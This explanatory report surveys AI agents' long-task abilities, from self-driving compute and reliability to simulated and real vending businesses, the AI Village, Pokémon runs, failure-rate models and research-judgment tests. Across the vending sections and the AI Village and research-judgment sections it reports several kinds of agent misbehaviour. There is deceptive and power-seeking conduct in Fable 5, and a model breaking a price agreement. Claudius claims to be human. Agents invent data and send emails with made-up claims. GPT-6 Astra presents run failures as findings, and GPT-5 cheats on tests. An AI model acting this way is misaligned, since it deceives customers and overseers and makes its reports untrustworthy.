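Tesla has taken on a broader task, driving on almost any road in cars that people already own, but a person still has to supervise. According to a *Fortune* headline from September 2026, the fine print of a Tesla advertisement requires the 93-year-old in it to watch the road. METR's disengagement data are not comparable to Waymo's crash rates, because a driver may take over when the car was about to act correctly. Even so, METR judged in 2025 that Waymo was probably far ahead.

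### Compute in the car and on the server

When Tesla introduced its own onboard computer in 2019, it gave the speed as 144 trillion operations a second, or 1.4e14. These are whole-number operations, so they are not strictly FLOP. That speed is near the bottom of the range of estimates for the human brain and about a seventh of the speed of one H100. Newer Teslas have faster computers.

A screen agent runs on servers, and its compute has to be worked out from the number of tokens it reads and writes. Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000 tokens for each long OSWorld task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 37,000. But an agent reads far more than it writes, because it keeps looking at new screenshots and rereading its own earlier steps. At OpenAI's rates for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, writing would account for $11 of Opus 4.8's $72 bill per task. The other $61 would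 pay for reading about 6 million tokens. Anthropic charges different rates, so the 6 million figure could be several times too high or too low.

| 1.6 hours of work | Operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Screen agent, writing only (GPT-5.5) | 4e15 | 1e11 FLOP per token |
| Screen agent, writing only (Opus 4.8) | 2e16 | 1e11 FLOP per token |
| Screen agent, reading and writing (Opus 4.8) | about 6e17 | estimated from the bill |
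| Tesla's 2019 computer at full speed | 8e17 | 1.4e14 operations a second |
| Human brain | 6e17 to 6e19 | 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s |

A car on a 1.6-hour drive and an agent on a 1.6-hour office task thus use roughly the same amount of computation, as far as these estimates can show. But the agent can pause for ten seconds before a difficult click, and its operator can rent more chips, while the car has to react within a fraction of a second using the computer it carries. In a tenth of a second, Tesla's 2019 computer can do 1.4e13 operations, enough to produce about 140 tokens from a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if memory could keep up. A driving model therefore has to be small or fast, and it can't reason at length about a strange situation before braking.

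### What held driving back

If an ordinary car can carry enough compute for much of the task, a lack of compute can't be the main reason self-driving took so long. Moravec's evolutionary account of why perception is hard for machines explains part of the delay, but cars' perception was good enough for long drives years before companies could remove the driver. According to METR, Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between human interventions since 2017, long before self-driving earned significant revenue. At 30 mph, 3,000 miles is 100 hours of driving, which gives a 50% horizon of 69 hours. METR cautions that the claim is hard to interpret, but taken literally, it means Waymo's horizon in 2017 was already longer than the one software agents reached in November 2026.

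It was not enough because people are extremely reliable drivers. They have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one about every 265,000 miles, which is a year of driving day and night at 30 mph. Their chance of completing a ten-mile trip without one is 99.996%. On OSWorld, people complete 72% of the tasks, so an agent could outperform them while failing more than a quarter of the time. Ho calls self-driving a classic example of work that needs a success rate of 95% or more. Spreadsheet errors also do less damage than driving errors, and someone can usually check a spreadsheet before a mistake causes harm.

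Proving this level of reliability takes a long time, as does achieving it. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its car has a lower rate, a company would have to drive it about 14 million miles, even if it never had a serious crash. One car driving nonstop at 30 mph would need 54 years. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover that distance in under four weeks, but the company first had to persuade regulators and passengers to let a large fleet onto the streets. Its researchers published a comparison with human drivers after 7.1 million miles, over which people would have had only one or two serious crashes. Miles driven before a major software change are also weaker evidence about the current car.

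Rare events also make driving systems hard to train. A car cannot safely learn from thousands of real collisions the way OpenAI Five could learn from thousands of lost practice games. Developers can simulate traffic, but they have to think of the unusual situations to include, and other road users are as hard to imitate as the human players in Diplomacy.

A shortage of ordinary driving data looks like a weaker explanation. Tesla can collect recordings from millions of customers' cars, far more than Waymo's fleet can supply, yet Waymo, not Tesla, removed the driver at scale. This comparison is only suggestive, because Waymo's cars also carry more sensors and rely on detailed maps. Waymo chose its cities, mapped their roads and added new areas gradually, which reduced the number of unfamiliar situations a car would meet. OpenAI simplified Dota 2 in a similar way by limiting the characters.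 Tesla's system has to handle nearly the whole range of roads, and it has continued to need a human supervisor.

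## Running a shop or a long game without human help

Running a small shop is hard for AI because the work goes on for months. Today's order depends on what is already on its way, who has paid and which prices customers refused. The shopkeeper needs strategic tracking to follow all of this, and sustained agency to keep working without human help. Mistakes are less serious than in driving, where they can kill someone. A shopkeeper who orders too many crisps loses a few dollars and can order fewer next week.

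### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, tested both abilities with a simulated business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It searches the web for popular products and emails orders to wholesalers. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies using real product data, and the goods arrive a few days later. A second agent simulates the person who fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the day of the week, the season and the weather.

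Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours of real time. The agent can see only the latest 30,000 tokens, its context window, so it has a scratchpad and two databases for notes.

For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the game beforehand played it for five hours through a chat window. The score is the business's net worth at the end, and each model played five times.

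| Player | Average score | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | Still selling at day 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The best model beat the person on average but sold nothing in its worst run. The person played only once, which is too few runs to show how much human results vary, though they thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played.

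Most of the failed runs went wrong in the same way. On the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent orders its assistant to fill the machine. The goods don't arrive until later that day, so the assistant reports an error. A person would wait a few hours or check the stock again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. o3-mini started writing its commands as ordinary text and could not use any of its tools for the last 1,300 messages.

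In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's remaining stock and average daily sales, and found that sales rose at weekends, which the human player had missed. The same model could therefore do the job for months in one run and lose track of what it was doing within three weeks in another.

### Breakdowns and the full window

The agents do not seem to have failed because they ran out of memory. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day a model's context window filled up and the day its sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. GPT-4o mini, a small model, did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000.

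Nine averages of five runs each are weak evidence. Old messages also start to drop out only when the window is full, and an agent may not need a lost message until weeks later. The delivery mistake is better evidence against a simple shortage of memory, because the agent could have corrected it by checking the inventory again. More room for notes would not have helped much either, because Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read one back.

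### A simulated year

Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Vending-Bench, simulates a full year of business. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, deliveries come late or not at all, and customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. The score is the year-end cash balance. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent sees the latest 69,000 tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

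The newest scores come from a version in which three models ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is 22 times the starting money, but only 18% of the $63,000 estimated for a strong human. The comparison with a human is loose because no one has actually achieved the $63,000, and because competitors on the same street take some of the sales.

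Another benchmark, *AutoVend* (2026), puts the agent in charge of a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock. Such programs typically reorder whenever stock falls below a set level. They cannot negotiate or plan a promotion, but they apply the rule every time.

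Simulated profits may also overstate how much the models would earn in a real shop. In the San Francisco test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the deceptive and power-seeking conduct of some earlier Claude models. Slides from an Andon Labs talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026) quote Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A real shop that skipped such payments would lose customers or be sued.

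### A real shop in an office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the model Claudius and told it to make a profit by stocking popular products. Willison's *Project Vend* lists its tools, which included web search, a place for notes and a way to talk to customers on Slack, Anthropic's messaging system.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". According to the follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), the original shop lost money over time. Staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and for a while it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. These lapses differ from the delivery mistake in the simulator. Claudius's instructions stated its purpose, but it still let friendly customers talk it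 out of making a profit.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff stepped in regularly. The agents handled small tasks well but were poor at long-term planning. One sold credits at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from customers at a very high interest rate.

In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius software for managing customer records and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The company kept changing the setup, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the software. A benefit from the software would be consistent with the earlier failures, because a shopkeeper that can look up a customer's past orders and agreements has less to keep in its own notes.

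Andon Labs has since given agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to run. The agents posted job ads, interviewed candidates and hired people. Hiring someone is a much shorter task than keeping a café profitable for a year.

### The AI Village

The charity behind the website AI Digest has run the AI Village every weekday since April 2025. Agents there get a new open-ended goal about once a week, such as organising an event or raising money, whereas a shopkeeper has one goal, measured by a bank balance. Each agent has its own computer, an email account and access to a group chat.

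Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agents' only lasting memory is text they write for themselves. After about 40 actions, an agent writes down what to keep and starts again with little more than those notes. When the notes grow too long, it has to shorten them. It can also have another model search the old logs, but only if it recognises that something is missing. One agent's notes stopped mentioning that it had a Twitter account, and it never posted there again.

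Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how 19 models pursued 16 goals. OpenAI's o3 often filled gaps with invented data and later treated the data as real. It once announced a 93-person contact list that did not exist, the other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks misclicking, recorded the failures in its notes as software faults, and then expected more faults. In another project, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment that needed 126. AI Digest reports that the agents then discovered they had never set up the conditions they wanted to compare.

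People helped the agents a great deal in the early months, when viewers could write in the chat. In that period the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and gathered 23 people for an event in a park. Staff later closed the chat to viewers and now send one to four steering messages in a typical 20-hour week. The agents also need staff approval before they first contact a stranger. Staff introduced such limits after Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most with made-up claims about partnerships or users.

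Newer agents need less human help. Claude Opus 4.5 built 18 exhibits for an online museum while Claude 3.7 Sonnet built eight, and GPT-5.2 did not keep abandoning the goal to work on spreadsheets, as o3 had. But the newer agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the second charity drive raised only $510. The main reason was a smaller human audience, so the total is a poor measure of ability. Still, the agents directed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. It produced far more than the 2025 agents had, but on a site with few potential donors.

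Shortening the notes can also change their meaning. Gemini 3.1 had listed some online discussions to skip because the agents in them kept repeating themselves. When it shortened its notes, this became a warning that reading those discussions could cause "context collapse within the simulation".

In May 2026 the staff asked the agents to improve their memory, and several independently chose to keep very short notes that pointed to longer files. Two cut their notes by 93% and 95%, according to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 had sent duplicate messages despite a rule against them in its notes, and concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a script that holds back each message until the agent has filled in a short check, so the rule applies even if the agent forgets it.

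### Finishing Pokémon

In the video game Pokémon Red, the player crosses towns and caves, collects creatures and solves puzzles. The game records the player's position, possessions and victories exactly, so an agent mainly has to remember what it has tried and where things are. Anthropic's David Hershey set up a public stream of Claude playing the game. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* follows three versions of the model.

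Claude Opus 4.5 spent 50,000 reasoning steps in one office building, more than it had spent on the whole game until then, because it kept ignoring the key card on the floor. A mansion with switches and barriers took another 112,000 steps, partly because the model wrote down wrong conclusions about which switch did what. Opus 4.6 reached the final cave in only about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months. The cave's puzzles require pushing boulders onto switches. Opus 4.6 once made a note of what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, but it later deleted the note while tidying its memory files.

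Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could recognise the switches and was quicker to drop failing approaches. Hershey had also given it tools to zoom in, save screenshots and queue more button presses per step, but he had removed an older aid, a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's decisions. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away an item that lets the player escape from caves. Earlier versions had used it when stuck, which reset their progress. Nobody has run the old models with the new tools, so we don't know how much the model itself improved.

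All the models were also trained on walkthroughs of the game, so they could often identify roughly where to go next, though not how to solve the individual puzzles. That makes playing Pokémon easier than running a new business, which has no walkthrough.

Claude Fable 5 later completed a related game, Pokémon FireRed, using only screenshots, without maps or other navigation aids. Anthropic also found that in the card game Slay the Spire, giving it files for its own notes improved its performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This is the clearest sign that models are getting better at using the notes they keep.

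### A half-life for agents

The cases so far show that agents fail on long work but not how quickly success should fall as the work gets longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time, and one failure ruins the task. Its success rate then halves with each additional 50% horizon, like a radioactive substance that loses half its atoms in each half-life. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and t the length of the task:

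chance of success = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

- At 80%, ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322, so the horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon.
- At 90%, the ratio is 0.152, or about 1/7.
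- At 99%, it is 0.0145, or about 1/70.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in METR's first results. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered that close enough given the noise in the data. The match is worse for GPT-5, with 44 minutes predicted and 25 measured.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea of a constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one more number, k, to the formula:

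chance of success = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. The table shows the three curves for GPT-5, using METR's original 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

| | Constant rate | k = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
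| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 7 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 9% | 23% | 26% |

The constant-rate curve overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. The other two curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differed by a factor of 20 in Hamilton's fits. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time therefore has little idea how long a task to give it.

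Hamilton's estimate of k for people is about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If a person and an agent have the same 50% horizon, the formula gives the person a 20% chance of completing a task ten times that long, and the agent a 6% chance. This may be because people are better at repairing their earlier mistakes, or because METR's human results combine people of different ability, and the strong ones account for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

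A similar mixture can mislead about AI. If some tasks are easier than others of the same length, the average failure rate appears to fall even when it is constant or rising within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that curves like those above cannot distinguish this effect from a real fall within tasks. It also reports experiments on chains of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, an open model, got the first 24 sums right in 87% of runs when the chain had 24 sums, but in only 72% when it had 48, even though the first 24 sums were identical. Most of the difference came from the longer list of numbers in the model's instructions.

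This makes it harder to predict performance on long tasks from performance on short ones. The constant-rate model assumes that an hour of work is equally hard wherever it occurs, but these AI models did worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task. The sums are artificial and the AI models are small, so the size of the effect may be different for running a shop.

### What goes wrong over months

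In the half-life model, agents fail because errors accumulate. That fits a proof, which one false step ruins, better than a shop, where the owner can correct a bad price the next morning. A shop's success depends on the share of mistakes that the agent repairs. If an agent makes 60 serious mistakes in a year and has a 99% chance of repairing each one, it has a 55% chance of repairing them all. If its chance of repairing each one is 90%, its chance of repairing them all falls to 0.2%. The early Vending-Bench agents made a trivial mistake about a delivery and then made it worse, so better recovery would have helped them more than better judgment about their products.

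A second explanation is that the models do not learn on the job. A human shopkeeper gets better over three months, but a model's parameters stay the same however long it runs, so anything it learns has to fit into its notes. After deleting one line of text, the Pokémon agent had to rediscover what a switch looked like, which a child who had seen one would not need to do. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from its notes, as with Gemini's software faults. Written rules are still a weak substitute for habits, although the Fable 5 result shows that models can get better at learning through notes without any change to how that learning works.

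The shortage may also be in the training data. The internet has many finished products, such as reports, programs and annual accounts, but far fewer complete records of the thousands of small decisions, dead ends and changes of mind that led to them. Such text includes good business plans but rarely shows anyone carrying one out. Pokémon fits this explanation, since the walkthroughs supplied a plan for the whole game and the agents got stuck where the walkthroughs were vague.

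These explanations overlap. A fourth, which helps to sort the tasks, is that the hard ones are those a newcomer could not take over from notes. Suppose a company's manager were replaced every hour by an equally able stranger with two pages of notes from the previous one. A warehouse would survive because stock, orders and payments are on record. A delicate negotiation might not, since much of what the manager knows about the other side was never written down. An agent in the AI Village is in roughly the same position, as it starts again from its notes after every 40 actions.

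The argument explains why customer records could help Claudius, since they let a newcomer look up part of what the manager knew. It is also consistent with METR's view that its time horizons measure the work of people new to a project. But it does not explain the delivery mistake, which a newcomer with one sentence of instructions would have avoided. Better notes or a longer context window would also move tasks across the boundary, and both have improved.

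### The price of remembering

Running a simulated vending machine takes little compute per month. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs in the first benchmark covered about four months on average, so 25 million tokens is about 6 million per simulated month. The second benchmark takes 60 to 100 million tokens a year, or 5 to 8 million a month. At the 1e11 FLOP per token assumed throughout, 6 million tokens take 6e17 FLOP, or ten minutes of a human brain's computation. The human player took a little over two hours for each simulated month.

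The model wrote very little of the 25 million tokens. If half of the 2,000 messages in a run came from the model, and it read 30,000 tokens before writing each one, it read 30 million tokens in total, which roughly accounts for all 25 million. The published figure for the second benchmark is labeled as output tokens, but most of those are probably also text the model read. The simulation charges the agent $100 for every million tokens it writes, so writing them all would cost $6,000 to $10,000, which is implausibly large for a business that starts with $500.

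How much an agent rereads depends on how it remembers. Suppose it takes 3,000 steps in a year and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. If it rereads everything each time, the total grows with the square of the number of steps:

1,000 × 3,000² / 2 = 4.5 billion tokens

The table compares this with a fixed window and with a summary like those in the AI Village, assumed here to be 5,000 tokens long.

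| What the agent reads at each step | Tokens in a year | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 4.5 billion | 4.5e20 |
| The latest 69,000 tokens | 200 million | 2e19 |
| A summary, plus up to 40 recent steps | 76 million | 8e18 |
| Human player, at 27 hours of work | – | 1e20 |

An agent that rereads everything would use more compute than the person, while one that works from summaries would use less than a tenth as much. Summaries cut compute by a factor of about 60, before counting the extra compute needed for attention over millions of tokens. Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* describes a setup for playing Pokémon that keeps even less in context: the model sees only one screenshot and its own notes at each turn. To save compute this way, the agent has to decide what to leave out before it knows what it will need.

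Servers can narrow the gap by storing intermediate results for text they have already processed, but they can reuse those results only while the beginning of the text stays the same. A moving window changes the beginning at every step because it drops the oldest message, whereas a summary stays fixed for 40 steps. Compared with a moving window, summaries therefore save more in practice than the table shows.

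Actual bills for running agents are modest. The AI Village costs about $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents working 20 hours a week, or at most about $8 per agent-hour. An unreliable AI shopkeeper still costs more through bad purchases, such as tungsten cubes, than through its running costs.

### Whether training can supply agency

Erdil expects sustained agency to be one of the later abilities AI acquires. Matthew Barnett, who founded the AI company Mechanize with him and Tamay Besiroglu, has replied that targeted training may be enough to produce it. Developers spent years training models mainly to predict text and answer questions, so models may be weak at agency because of that training rather than because of a deep obstacle. Models were likewise poor at mathematical reasoning until developers rewarded them for correct answers, and then improved within two years from school contests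 to open problems.

AI developers already have enough compute for such training. A simulated year of 100 million tokens takes about 1e19 FLOP, so a million practice years would take 1e25, about as much as DeepSeek's first round of training for V4-Pro. For comparison, OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of Dota games. A good simulator is harder to get. A bank balance is easy to score, but a model rewarded for it can learn to cheat simulated suppliers or ignore refunds, and Andon Labs believes that training environments already reward such conduct. Running a real shop gives accurate feedback, but each year of practice takes a full year.

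Progress since 2025 has been faster than a forecast of slow progress would suggest, which supports Barnett. Agents went from closing a simulated business over a late delivery to trading at a profit for a year, and from getting stuck in the middle of Pokémon to finishing it from screenshots. Much of this progress came in settings that keep an exact record of the situation, and some came from software that people added. Erdil's position is strongest where there is no such record. Even where there is one, *AutoVend* found that in October 2026 most agents still managed stock less well than a fixed rule.

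## Research judgment and office work without quick feedback

Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a research plan, a chart or a newsletter article is good, because there is no number to check every day, like a shopkeeper's bank balance. That judgment may look wrong a year later. AI models now produce passable work of this kind, but in November 2026 none of the leading ones met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

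### Eleven tasks from one employer

Epoch AI built its test from work its staff do regularly. The October 2026 version had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI graded the results by hand against a rubric listing what it would expect from a person doing the same job. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to a model.

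| Model | Round | Average share of the rubric met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% |

The two November models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so ordinary benchmark scores would not have revealed the 17-point difference between them.

A model that scores 65% may still leave a person with more than a third of the work, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, models may be meeting the easier items. For instance, they can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had handed it in, and an editor has to find the mistakes before fixing them.

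Mistakes in research judgment can be hard to find. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code ran and produced real data, so a software test would have passed, and catching the mistake required a reader to suspect that the result was too strange to be true.

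In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while an Epoch AI designer made a simple one. In the November round, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

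The models came closest on better-defined work. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI took that task out of the test and now partly automates it. Removing tasks once AI can do them makes it more likely that AI will fail all the remaining ones. The finding that "none met the standard" therefore applies only to the tasks left in the test, which all come from one organisation.

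### A researcher forecasts his own replacement

The test came from an experiment in February 2026, when Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI agents. He was dissatisfied with benchmarks such as OpenAI's GDPval, which covers office tasks from across the US economy and took hundreds of experts to build. GPT-5.2 had matched industry professionals on it soon after its release, but the effect on the economy was barely visible. Ho instead judged the agents' work by whether he would use it, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the results.

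| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for Epoch AI's GATE model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but with too many errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

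Of the three tasks, writing the article most clearly required judgment. Ho supplied the topic, the survey results and earlier articles to show the style. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and explained one result with claims the data didn't support. Ho then gave the model about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback. The new draft had graphs and links but also new errors, and he decided it would be easier to rewrite it from scratch.

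Ho found writing the article easier than building the website, but he expected AI to take longer to learn to write the article. He could extrapolate METR's time horizons for the website but had no similar trend for the article. He also thought AI companies would put more effort into programming because it is worth more to them. By his figures, the US has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writers earning around $70,000. The engineers' total pay is therefore roughly nine times the writers'.

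The website forecast already looks cautious. Ho expected agents to have a 50% horizon of about a day by the end of 2026, but the reported figure is now about a working week. He guessed that the website would take a person several days. If METR's horizons applied to it, an agent would now have about an even chance of completing the task, a year ahead of his date. The article forecast is harder to assess because the November results cover whole categories of work, and he might still throw away a draft that scored 82% on a rubric.

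Even if all three forecasts came true, Ho would not expect to lose his job at once. He gives the example of preparing questions for Epoch AI's podcast. If a model wrote better questions than the staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation.

### Designing tests and weighing arguments

METR added judgment tasks to its November 2026 update to find out how much of AI research models could do. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which relays MIT Technology Review's account, the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

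Press accounts differ on how close the models came, and some put the newest ones slightly above the bar. That could be consistent with the count of zero useful designs if the bar marks a competent proposal rather than one METR would actually use. The models could also have some ability despite that count. If the staff had graded 20 designs and found none useful, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. But the result does show that current models can't routinely do this part of METR's work.

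The designer of an evaluation, unlike someone solving it, has to guess how a future model might cheat, which results would change someone's mind and whether the task measures the intended skill. METR's staff sometimes guess wrong, which is why they changed or removed dozens of tasks in their January update. They usually discover such faults only after running models on a task many times.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had run a similar test in September, when it had Claude Opus 5.5 assess conceptual arguments that people had already rated. No one can prove such ratings correct, so these tests have to treat human judgment as the standard, and a model that spotted a flaw the raters had missed would lose marks for it. The result on philosophical arguments is therefore weaker evidence than the result on evaluation designs, which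 METR's researchers could judge by whether they wanted to use them.

Similar weaknesses appear when a model runs a whole project. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

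### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has far more real work to measure than Epoch AI or METR. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect its own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

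METR's curve makes it possible to compare the 46% with its own tasks. The midpoint between two and four hours, on a scale of doublings, is about 2.8 hours. With the slope METR uses (β ≈ 0.6), a 46% success rate at that length gives:

- distance below the midpoint: ln(0.54 / 0.46) / 0.6 ≈ 0.27 doublings
- 50% horizon: 2.8 hours / 2^0.27 ≈ 2.3 hours

A working week is about 17 times as long. OpenAI's agents therefore do much worse on employees' tasks than METR's latest horizon would suggest, even though both sets of tasks are mostly technical. This assumes that METR's slope holds inside OpenAI and that none of the requests are impossible.

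Quick feedback makes a skill easier to train, but AI can still fail at tasks that use the skill, even when a program can check the results. Engineers can time inference software and test its output, yet the agents failed three quarters of the complex tasks. Such software has to work with a large existing system and particular chips, so much of what an engineer needs to know may be missing from the instructions.

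Data on what people delegate to AI agree with the judgment tests. Epoch AI has divided AI research into six categories containing more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. OpenAI used this framework to sort its agents' activity. Between January and August 2026, agents took on more work implementing ideas and running experiments but still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Researchers may do the planning themselves because they enjoy it or don't trust an agent with it, so these data are only indirect evidence of what agents can do.

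Research can still speed up a great deal while people do the planning. A heavily redacted METR study in early November suggested that AI might be doubling the rate of AI progress at Anthropic. If judgment takes a share s of researchers' time and agents make everything else k times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If judgment takes a fifth of the time and doesn't speed up, while everything else goes three times as fast, the work as a whole goes 2.1 times as fast. It can't go more than five times as fast, however much the other tasks improve. This calculation covers only people's time, and a laboratory also has to wait for its experiments to run.

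### What automatic scoring leaves out

METR's tasks differ from OpenAI's in both the work and the grading, so comparing results across them cannot separate the two effects. METR isolated the effect of grading by scoring the same code both automatically and by having people judge the whole contribution. Agents scored worse when people judged it. A program can give the right output and still be badly documented, lack its own tests or be so awkwardly written that colleagues would refuse to maintain it.

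Cheating inflates automatic scores too, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning turned up many cases.

If reviewers accepted only 60% of the code that passes its tests, whatever the length of the task, GPT-5's 50% time horizon would fall to about a seventh, from 137 minutes to about 19. For half of all attempts to end in accepted code, 83% would have to pass the tests, because 0.83 × 0.6 is about 0.5. On the curve METR first fitted for GPT-5, the pass rate is 83% for tasks of about 19 minutes and 50% for tasks of 137 minutes.

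This could explain much of the gap at OpenAI even if research judgment itself is not weak. It also suggests a fairly easy remedy in software, where a team can write down many of its expectations and check some of them with a program. Epoch AI would find it harder to write a check for whether a finding is the important one.

### Training on slow and disputed grades

Suppose a developer wants to teach research judgment by reinforcement learning and needs grades for a million attempts. A program that takes one second to grade each attempt would finish in 17 minutes on a thousand processors. Experts who spend half an hour on each attempt would need 500,000 hours, or 250 working years. At $100 an hour, that costs $50 million. A large AI company can afford this, but it would have more trouble finding 250 people with good research judgment who are willing to spend a year grading.

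Experts also disagree. Suppose each grade says which of two pieces of work is better, and is right with probability q. When the two are close in quality, the number of grades needed to detect the difference grows roughly in proportion to:

1 / (2q − 1)²

Graders who are right 90% of the time need about 1.6 times as many comparisons as perfect ones. At 70% they need 6 times as many, and at 60% they need 25 times as many. More comparisons make up for random disagreement but don't correct a mistake that all the graders share. For example, if they all like confident writing, the model learns to write confidently.

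Using AI graders, as DeepSeek does, would remove the shortage of experts. But Hong found that models rate their own output above better human work, which is a serious problem for this approach in research. Such a grader would reward the model for staying as it is, and more grading would not correct the mistake the two share.

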